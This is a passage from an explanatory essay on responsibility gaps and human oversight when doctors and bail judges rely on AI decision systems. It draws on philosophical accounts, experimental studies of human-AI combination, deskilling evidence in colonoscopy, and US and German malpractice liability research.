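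A more practical objection to Königs is that somebody has to find out who was careless. If eight teams at four companies supplied the data, code and tests, investigators may never identify the careless one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people will take less care as more of them have legitimate excuses.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse although nobody was at fault. They think society can accept such failures if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the hard part with AI is deciding what counts as reasonable care, and that leaving this to engineers would give them too much power. Their criticism is fair and calls for better standards, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame for every harm.

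### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks a few are good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which every option leaves some serious obligation unmet. A physician who has time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, will fail one of them whatever she does. People cope with such choices by telling themselves there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the guilt.

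A machine could make some of these choices without distress. But delegating to it spares doctors and managers the burden only if others don't then look for someone to blame. So Danaher rejects premise 5 for tragic choices and holds that the responsibility gap is valuable in some of them. He adds that people should decide openly and in advance when to delegate, and should delegate only to a reliable system that takes the competing considerations into account.

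Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't reduce the delegator's responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is terrible, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. Danaher seems right about blame, but a patient who doesn't get treatment can still ask why the managers chose a system with those priorities.

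The doctor's decision about the scan had a right answer, since either there was a tumour or there wasn't, and following the system led her to the wrong one, so the decision was not tragic in this sense. Deciding how suspicious a shadow has to look before the system flags it is a better candidate. Suppose one setting catches 18 of 20 tumours, and another catches 19 but sends 60 more healthy people for follow-up tests. Someone has to choose between them. Danaher considers the objection that machines make such trade-offs harder to ignore, because people have to state them explicitly to program them. If so, delegation relieves the doctor mainly by moving the burden to whoever chooses the setting.

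### Meaningful human control

Other philosophers prefer to plan ahead so that fewer responsibility gaps arise. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over an AI system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that both conditions apply to the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures.

- **Tracking.** The arrangement must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
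- **Tracing.** For each relevant action, there must be at least one person in the chain of design, development and use who understands the system's abilities and limits well enough. She must also know that others may legitimately hold her to account for what it does, and be able to live up to that role.

The hospital would fail the tracking condition if its managers had made the system flag fewer scans to save money on biopsies, because the system would then respond to the budget at the expense of patients' health. The hospital would also fail if doctors with doubts could not get a second look at a scan. It could meet the tracing condition by having a head of radiology who knows how often the system misses faint tumours, has the power to change how doctors use it, and accepts that she must answer for the results.

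Tracing partly answers Matthias, because the head of radiology can be answerable without predicting what the system will say about a particular scan. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. He can be to blame for sending it, even if nobody can explain what it did. But if the head of radiology knew the system's limits and chose a sensible policy, the missed tumour is not her fault. Tracing gives the patient someone who can answer him, whether or not that person is to blame.

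The condition also depends heavily on what counts as understanding a system well enough. A hospital could give every doctor an hour of training and then claim that each of them was in control.

### The moral crumple zone and the crash in Tempe

Those doctors might become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Danaher cites this as one of the dangers of rushing to fill every responsibility gap.

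In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road at night. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone.

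Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the legal process relied on a narrow notion of control. Their approach would extend the inquiry to the company and its regulators, to avoid both scapegoating the operator and letting everyone off.

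The operator only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators contributed. People who watch a car drive itself for hours tend to stop paying attention, and Uber's managers could have planned for this. She may have deserved some blame, but she was the only person convicted.

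The doctor in the scan case looked carefully, but she had only her own reading to compare with the system's, and hers was less reliable, so more attention would not have helped her. If the hospital told her to use the system, gave her four minutes for each scan and then blamed her for not overruling it, she would fit Elish's description better than the operator does.

### What the patient can ask for

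People can have a duty to answer for a harm that wasn't their fault. Vallor and Vierkant give the example of someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees another driver scrape it. She owes her friend an account of what happened, and perhaps help with the police report. They suggest that people who suffer harm may want an apology, a remedy or a change in practice more than reasons.

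Mark Coeckelbergh treats answerability as a relation between the people who act and the people they affect, and concludes that those who use AI should be able to explain its decisions to the people affected. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard notes that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can understand a demand and respond to it. An AI system might help to explain a decision, but a patient who wants an apology needs it to come from a person.

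Vallor and Vierkant think the debate has focused too much on knowledge and control, because people often lack these even without AI. A doctor who misses a tumour without AI may not know why, and may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with it. She must still face the patient, and his distress may make her more careful. On their account, holding people responsible is partly a way of helping them become more responsible, and it works because they are vulnerable to other people's reactions.

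Their worry about AI is therefore a *vulnerability gap*. They imagine a patient who uploads his test results and gets a wrong diagnosis directly from a system, while a medical professional checks only occasional samples of its work. The professional belongs to a team of engineers and data scientists, none of whom has met the patient, and it isn't clear why she should be the one to answer for the error. If a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, that doctor would obviously be answerable, even if she understood the error no better than the team did.

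The patient with the missed tumour has a doctor who can tell him that she saw a shadow, why she followed the system and what she will do now. She can also report the error. But Vallor and Vierkant also describe an airline desk agent who has to face stranded passengers but has no power to rebook them. A doctor who could neither overrule the system nor get anyone to investigate it would be in much the same position.

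They admit that they have no complete solution. They may also overestimate how much having a doctor face her patients' anger protects future patients. A hospital might well prevent more harm by sending the developer the scans that the system got wrong, though this wouldn't replace talking to the patient.

*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (Gubka, Mindt and Schneider, 2025) argues that researchers who use AI enhancements, such as neural implants, to do some of their thinking are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, though the group that designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share that responsibility. By analogy, the doctor must correct and explain a diagnosis that she gave as her own, even if she relied on the system for most of it. But a researcher can usually delay publication until she has checked the result, while a doctor can't always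 delay treatment, so the same reliance on AI may be reasonable for the doctor even when it would be careless for the researcher.

Another proposal is that people should take responsibility for harms that were not their fault. Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build, and should therefore take responsibility for what those systems do. A parent who apologises and pays for a window that her child broke does something similar. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) apply the idea to opaque AI in healthcare. They accept that such AI creates responsibility gaps, but argue that using it is permissible if the relevant people voluntarily take on some of the responsibility, even though they are not strictly to blame.

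For the patient, this could mean that the developer and the hospital both apologise, investigate and pay for his care without waiting for proof of fault. The proposal's weakness is that they might not volunteer, or that only the doctor might. Vallor and Vierkant complain that proposals of this type don't fully address why it matters who takes responsibility. It would help if the hospital and the developer agreed on their shares before the first patient was scanned.

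### If she overrules the system and is wrong

Now suppose the system flags the shadow, but the doctor is confident it is an old scar. She overrules the system, and again the patient goes home with a tumour. Matthias's argument no longer applies, because the system was right and the doctor, who had control and had been warned, decided against it. If she dismissed the flag because she dislikes computers, or without looking at the scan again, she is to blame, and Tigard and Königs would readily agree.

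But she may have overruled the system for good reasons. The well-calibrated doctor from the earlier example did best by keeping her own answer in the half of her cases where she was 95% sure, and deferring to a 90% reliable system in the half where she was 65% sure. If her errors and the system's are independent, then over 2,000 cases she will overrule the system 140 times and be wrong in 45 of them, or about 32%. She will also follow it against her own judgment 380 times and be wrong in 65, or about 17%. So a doctor can overrule the system exactly when she should and still be wrong in nearly a third of those cases.

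A person can therefore be as blameless for mistakenly overruling the system as for mistakenly deferring to it. If so, a patient is again seriously injured and nobody is to blame, even though the system made no mistake. This supports Vallor and Vierkant's view that such gaps in responsibility are an ordinary part of human life. It also makes it hard to insist that blameless harm is intolerable whenever a machine causes it.

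The patient can learn more when the doctor overrules the system than when she follows an output she can't explain. She can tell him what she saw and why she took it for a scar, so the moral accountability gap is smaller. The argument from outsourcing doesn't apply, because she made the judgment herself. The developer also has less reason to take responsibility, unless the system displayed its warning so badly that she misread it. Danaher's argument doesn't help her, since she was trying to answer a factual question.

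Meaningful human control still requires the hospital to examine more than the doctor's conduct. Its managers gave her the power to overrule the system, and someone should have checked whether she was right often enough when she felt this sure. If nobody did, she could again become a moral crumple zone, perhaps more easily than before, because the records would show that she rejected a correct warning. In hindsight, that looks worse than following a system everyone trusted. To judge her fairly, the hospital needs a record of her confidence and reasons, made before anyone knew how the patient would fare.

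## Whether people know when to overrule a system

A doctor who is right 80% of the time can improve on a system that is right 90% of the time, but only if she overrules it much more often when she is right than when she is wrong. People who favour deference doubt that many users can do this, while people who favour a human final say often assume they can. Researchers have tested judges, radiologists and volunteers in experiments, and most did poorly, although a minority did well.

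### What a fair test must compare

A hospital that wants to know how well its doctors use a system needs three figures for the same kind of case: how often the doctors are right alone, how often the system is right alone, and how often the doctors are right when they can see its output. The second is easy to forget. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI system's predictions, but the system alone was right 73% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement on the person alone "augmentation" and an improvement on both the person and the system "synergy", which is what anyone who defends a human final say on grounds of accuracy has to show.

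Researchers also need to know who was right when a person overruled the system, but overruling it often prevents them from finding out. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial, and an algorithm may estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. If the algorithm recommends release but the judge detains the defendant, the defendant can do neither, so nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The same problem arises in medicine, because follow-up tests go mostly to patients whose scans looked suspicious to someone.

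One solution is to have better experts judge every case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess all 324 patients in their experiment, and used their average opinion as the standard. This gives every case an answer, but the answer is still an opinion, so if the five radiologists all miss the same thing, a system that catches it will look wrong.

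*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses data from a court that assigned defendants to judges more or less by chance, depending on who was on shift. Because strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, the lenient judges' records show roughly what the defendants detained by strict judges would have done if released. No judge releases everybody, so part of the estimate still depends on extrapolation.

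A randomised trial can avoid some of this guesswork. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she decides 1,000 cases without it and releases 750 people, of whom 150 offend again and 600 don't. In 1,000 cases with it, she releases 740, of whom 140 offend and 600 don't. Because the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. She released 600 of them in each group, so she must also have set bail needlessly for about the same number in each, though nobody knows what that number is. With the recommendation, she therefore released ten fewer people who went on to offend, and set bail needlessly no more often.

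This method shows whether the recommendation helped the judge. It can't show exactly how well the algorithm would have done alone, because when it advised release and the judge set bail, nobody could observe what would have happened if she had followed the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore calculate only a range for its performance.

### Do people and systems do better together?

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each in standard deviations so that they could average across very different tasks. People with an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the people or the system. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as calling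 a scan normal or abnormal.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the system performed better alone. Combining them raised performance by 0.46 above the people's when the people were better, but lowered it by 0.54 below the system's when the system was better. The researchers who ran the hotel review experiment used the same design to test how well birds were identified in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time, the system alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

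Someone who switched at random between her own answers and the system's would score between the two. People looking at hotel reviews scored 69%, no better than if they had sided with the system in a random 78% of disagreements. People looking at birds beat both their own score and the system's, so they must have had some ability to tell which answers to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on themselves, but they did not test this directly.

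If the experimental findings are right, giving people the final say will lose its advantage in accuracy on each task where systems become better than people. But many of the experiments used students or online workers on tasks that researchers chose for convenience, and the results varied a great deal for reasons the analysis could not explain. Participants also had very little to lose by being wrong.

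### Judges who overrule bail algorithms

Bail judges have more experience and more at stake. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases overall, including 12% of those where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she wants to detain more people than it recommends, which doesn't make her worse at predicting what defendants will do. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

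By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% did better. On average, the judges' overruling raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overruled the algorithm at random.

A court would find it hard to pick out that 10% of judges in advance. These judges had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so checking only how often each judge overruled it would reveal almost nothing about who was doing it well.

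The trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, had a different result. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases a defendant without a deposit. The trial's interim data cover 1,891 cases. The algorithm bases its recommendation on age and criminal history, and the judge agreed with it in about 70% of cases when she could not see it and about 76% when she could. Seeing it did not detectably improve her accuracy. The algorithm alone would have done worse than she did, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse than she did.

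These findings conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and an algorithm ranked defendants by risk, holding the release rate fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, including how strict they were. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but a new violent offence followed in only 5%, so it was almost bound to look too harsh when judged by violent reoffending. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The natural remedy is for the court to change the threshold once, rather than have judges correct for it one defendant at a time.

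Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on courts and conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find large gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to such advice.

### Doctors

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with an AI system's probability that a condition was present and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions improved the accuracy of 48% of all the radiologists, but average accuracy did not improve.

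When radiologists could see the system's predictions, their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to them. The predictions helped when the system gave a condition a low probability, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also tended to mislead radiologists who had been confident, and usually right, that a scan was clear. The benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

Trials of doctors using language models have had more mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, which is no real difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those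 with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The model helped doctors in one trial, but doctors with the model did not clearly outscore the model alone in either. Doctors might use newer models differently from GPT-4, which is now old.

The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from experiments that deliberately include wrong outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

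Doctors can trust a system too much or too little. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a review of AI for examining the digestive tract, says that doctors using these systems are often less accurate than the systems alone, and attributes this to both uncritical acceptance and the dismissal of valid alerts. Telling doctors to trust the system less would reduce uncritical acceptance but lead them to dismiss more valid alerts.

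### Why people overrule systems badly

People may have nothing to add to a system's judgment. Someone who has only the information the system has, and uses it less well, will usually make the result worse by overruling it. This probably explains the hotel review results, where people working alone did little better than chance, assuming half the reviews were fake.

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had something to add to the system's predictions. Seeing the clinical history, which the system did not have, brought their assessments about 4% closer to the expert standard. On an accuracy scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting of sick and healthy patients, the system scored 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' judgments would score 0.88, a modest gain.

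Their problem was in how they combined the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that they behaved roughly as follows:

log(new odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(shift in odds from the AI's score)

The weight of 0.26 means that the radiologists relied too little on the system's prediction, a tendency that Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

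The second mistake can lead a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. She sees a faint mark and thinks there is a 40% chance that this patient has it. The system analyses the same mark and puts the chance at 30%. This gives her no reason to worry more, and perhaps some reason to worry less. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so if she treats it as fresh evidence, she multiplies her odds by nearly four and goes from 40% to 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 50%. The radiologists in their study made a similar mistake, reporting higher probabilities on average when they saw uncertain predictions from the system.

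Double counting made some of the radiologists' readings worse. If they had only given the system too little weight, its predictions would still have helped them. A hospital that noticed the automation neglect and told its radiologists to trust the system more could do harm, because they would give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

Angelova and colleagues found that many judges also misused what they knew. Judges saw a report containing facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges or a note that the defendant was homeless. The best judges used these facts to improve their predictions, while the others gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these other judges became more likely to detain unrelated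 low-risk defendants. In a survey about what influenced their decisions to set bail, they gave much more importance than the best judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

Some people have useful knowledge, but their circumstances affect how well they can act on it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen reports of possible child abuse or neglect using a risk score. A software fault had produced wrong scores by miscalculating some information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. The screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they had enough autonomy to look up the correct records themselves. A screener who saw only the score could not have noticed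 the error.

This is some of the best evidence for giving people the final say, because a real system failed and people partly made up for it. It doesn't show that the screeners were good at overruling correct scores, or at spotting faults that left no trace in the records.

A person can also see that a recommendation is wrong but find it too risky to say so. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. She thinks this fits with judges expecting milder consequences for a mistake when the algorithm had recommended the same thing. A doctor who worries about being sued may reason similarly. But working conditions can't fully explain the bail judges' performance, because the best 10% worked in the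 same court, saw the same kind of report and also held hearings that usually lasted less than five minutes.

### What happens when someone changes the arrangement

Kempt and Nagel suggested that software should respond only after the physician has given her own diagnosis. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists read 50 patients' scans without the system and then again with it. They found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality, so judging first doesn't seem to be enough to make people combine the two opinions well. It is still useful because it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before she could copy the system's answer.

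Many developers try to help users by showing how confident a system is or by explaining its output. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. That finding comes mostly from comparisons between experiments, so it could miss a benefit in particular settings. The radiologists always saw the system's confidence, since its output was a probability, and they benefited when that probability was close to zero. Uncertain predictions misled them, even though these also disclosed the system's uncertainty.

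Giving people a stronger reason to be accurate hasn't worked either. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, but it had no significant effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing re-election, who have an unusually strong reason to avoid visible mistakes. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure made the judges more cautious but no better at choosing whom to detain.

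The most promising change is to have either the system or a person decide most cases, instead of having them decide every case together. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to let the system decide the scans it is confident about and send most of the others to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis were very harmful, radiologists would need to read only about 51% of cases. Compared with having a radiologist read every scan at $10 each, this would reduce errors and save about $4.90 per case.

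These figures come from combining the experiment's results on paper, one condition at a time, and nobody has yet shown that a hospital would get them in practice. Radiologists might read differently if they knew they were receiving only scans the system had found difficult. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive, at 0.22, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

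Ben-Michael and colleagues also used their bail data to work out when it would be best to show the judge the algorithm's recommendation. They found it was best only when the defendant scored fairly high for both missing court and new crime and the algorithm also flagged a risk of violence. In most cases, the judge would do as well or better without the recommendation, but the overall improvement from showing it selectively was small.

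Judges and radiologists also differ a great deal among themselves, so a hospital might want to give more discretion to the doctors who use it well. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably identifies them, at least among the radiologists. A 2026 study by Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that radiologists with well-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the system. This fits the earlier rule that a doctor should overrule a system only when her calibrated confidence exceeds its reliability on such cases. Hospitals could also measure this calibration and perhaps teach it.

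### Do people lose their skills?

A doctor who gets used to a system may become worse at working without it, which would make her less able to tell when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. The study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen.

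Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

The drop is worrying because detection protects patients from cancer. But the study had no comparison group and didn't assign the periods at random, so the season or a change in the kind of patients could account for some of the fall. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that differences between the patients should, if anything, have made detection more likely in the later period. That makes a change in patients a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out others.

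A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
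|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later figure looks better than their first, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure. Some of these doctors also did very few procedures in the last period, and one did only 14.

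Together, the two studies are consistent with a smaller loss of skill than the Polish estimate alone suggests. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of around 15 or 20% would fit both results, though the studies counted slightly different things. Neither tested whether doctors became worse at rejecting the software's false alarms, which is the skill they would need to overrule it.

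### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms that governments use. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.

Green also thinks that such policies can do harm by making a faulty system seem legitimate. A public office that wants to buy a doubtful algorithm can promise that an official will check every output, instead of showing that the algorithm works. If the algorithm later harms someone, the office and the vendor can blame the official for not catching the error. Green would require the office to justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that its oversight plan works, and let the public examine both before it goes ahead.

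The evidence from courts and hospitals mostly supports Green's first claim, although the child-welfare screeners are an exception. Green could reply that families shouldn't have had to depend on screeners to notice a fault that the county could have found by testing its software. That seems right, but it is a reason to test the software as well as keep the screeners, since no test finds everything.

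His demand for evidence is reasonable but hard to meet. When a doctor overrules a system on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so her overruling improves accuracy only if she is right more than half the time she does it. If she was right in 60 of 100 such cases, her true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so even this record is only weak evidence that she is helping. If she overrules the system in 18% of cases, as the bail judges did, she will have to read more than 550 scans to reach 100 disagreements, and the hospital will have to find out the correct answer for each one.

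## Where liability law puts the cost of error, and how that shapes deference

The patient whose tumour the doctor and the system missed may need money for treatment, whether or not anyone deserves blame. He can seek it from the doctor, the hospital that deployed the system, or the company that made it, and he has to prove something different in each case. The rules also affect later patients, because a doctor who knows which mistakes could get her sued may consider that when she disagrees with the system.

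### The doctor

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the patient's injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common framework in the United States and Germany. The dispute is often about the breach. US courts traditionally compare a doctor's conduct with custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally use. Some now ask instead what a reasonable doctor would have done, as *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains.

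Under a standard based on custom, courts judge the treatment the doctor gave, not the quality of the advice she received. If the patient is injured only when he gets the wrong treatment, the results depend on whether the advice was right and whether the doctor followed it, as shown below.

| | The system advised customary care | The system advised something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it and it was right | No injury | No injury |
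| She followed it and it was wrong | Injury, probably no liability | Injury, probably liability |
| She rejected it and it was right | Injury, probably liability | Injury, probably no liability |
| She rejected it and it was wrong | No injury | No injury |

When a patient is injured, the doctor's liability depends on whether the treatment was customary. A doctor who gives the usual dose is protected even if an excellent AI system had warned that it would fail. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* conclude that the "safest" way to use medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. But if the system is more accurate than the doctor, using it this way loses most of its benefit.

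Custom can also change. Once most hospitals use a system for a certain kind of scan, a doctor who ignores it may be departing from custom. Custom is a less definite guide for reading scans than for choosing doses. Missing a tumour is never customary practice, so the question is whether a competent radiologist could have missed the tumour in question.

The best reason to make the doctor pay is that she is often the last person who can prevent the injury, and the threat of a lawsuit gives her a reason to look carefully. But she can't test or repair the system, and usually can't choose it, which is the best reason not to make her pay for its faults. Doing so does little to correct them and may turn her into a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had little control over. The patient also gets no compensation from her if she was careful.

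### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects the advice

In the United States, if a malpractice case goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was negligent. Most cases settle before trial, but the likely verdict affects the settlement.

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version of the scenario, so the doctor's choice turned out to be wrong whether or not it followed the AI's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

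Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The average ratings were as follows.

| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
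| Gave the standard dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, but its other statistics imply 6.07.)

In the first two rows, the patient received the same dose and came to harm, but in 2020 the doctor's rating was 1.22 points lower if the system had recommended the other dose. The difference was the same for the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the rating by only 0.68 points on average, so following the system affected participants' ratings nearly twice as much as following custom.

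The four US ratings were in the same order in 2023 as in the earlier study, but following the system raised the rating by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a replication, which is fair for the pattern but not for the size of the effect. It is hard to say whether opinions changed, because both studies excluded a large share of participants, mainly for failing checks or not finishing.

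German physicians were generally more lenient, and they rated the doctor who followed the advice about the same whether the advised dose was standard or nonstandard. They gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. But these physicians worked at only four university hospitals, and many may have had little experience as court experts. In both Germany and the United States, the 2023–24 participants saw no clear difference between accepting and rejecting advice to give the nonstandard dose.

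Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect for radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a missed chest abnormality delayed treatment, and the patient died.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, half did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters did.

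Telling participants about the system's errors helped the radiologist. When the system had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it doesn't.

Hindsight probably makes matters worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they are hard to convince that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. If an AI system pointed it out at the time, they will be even harder to convince.

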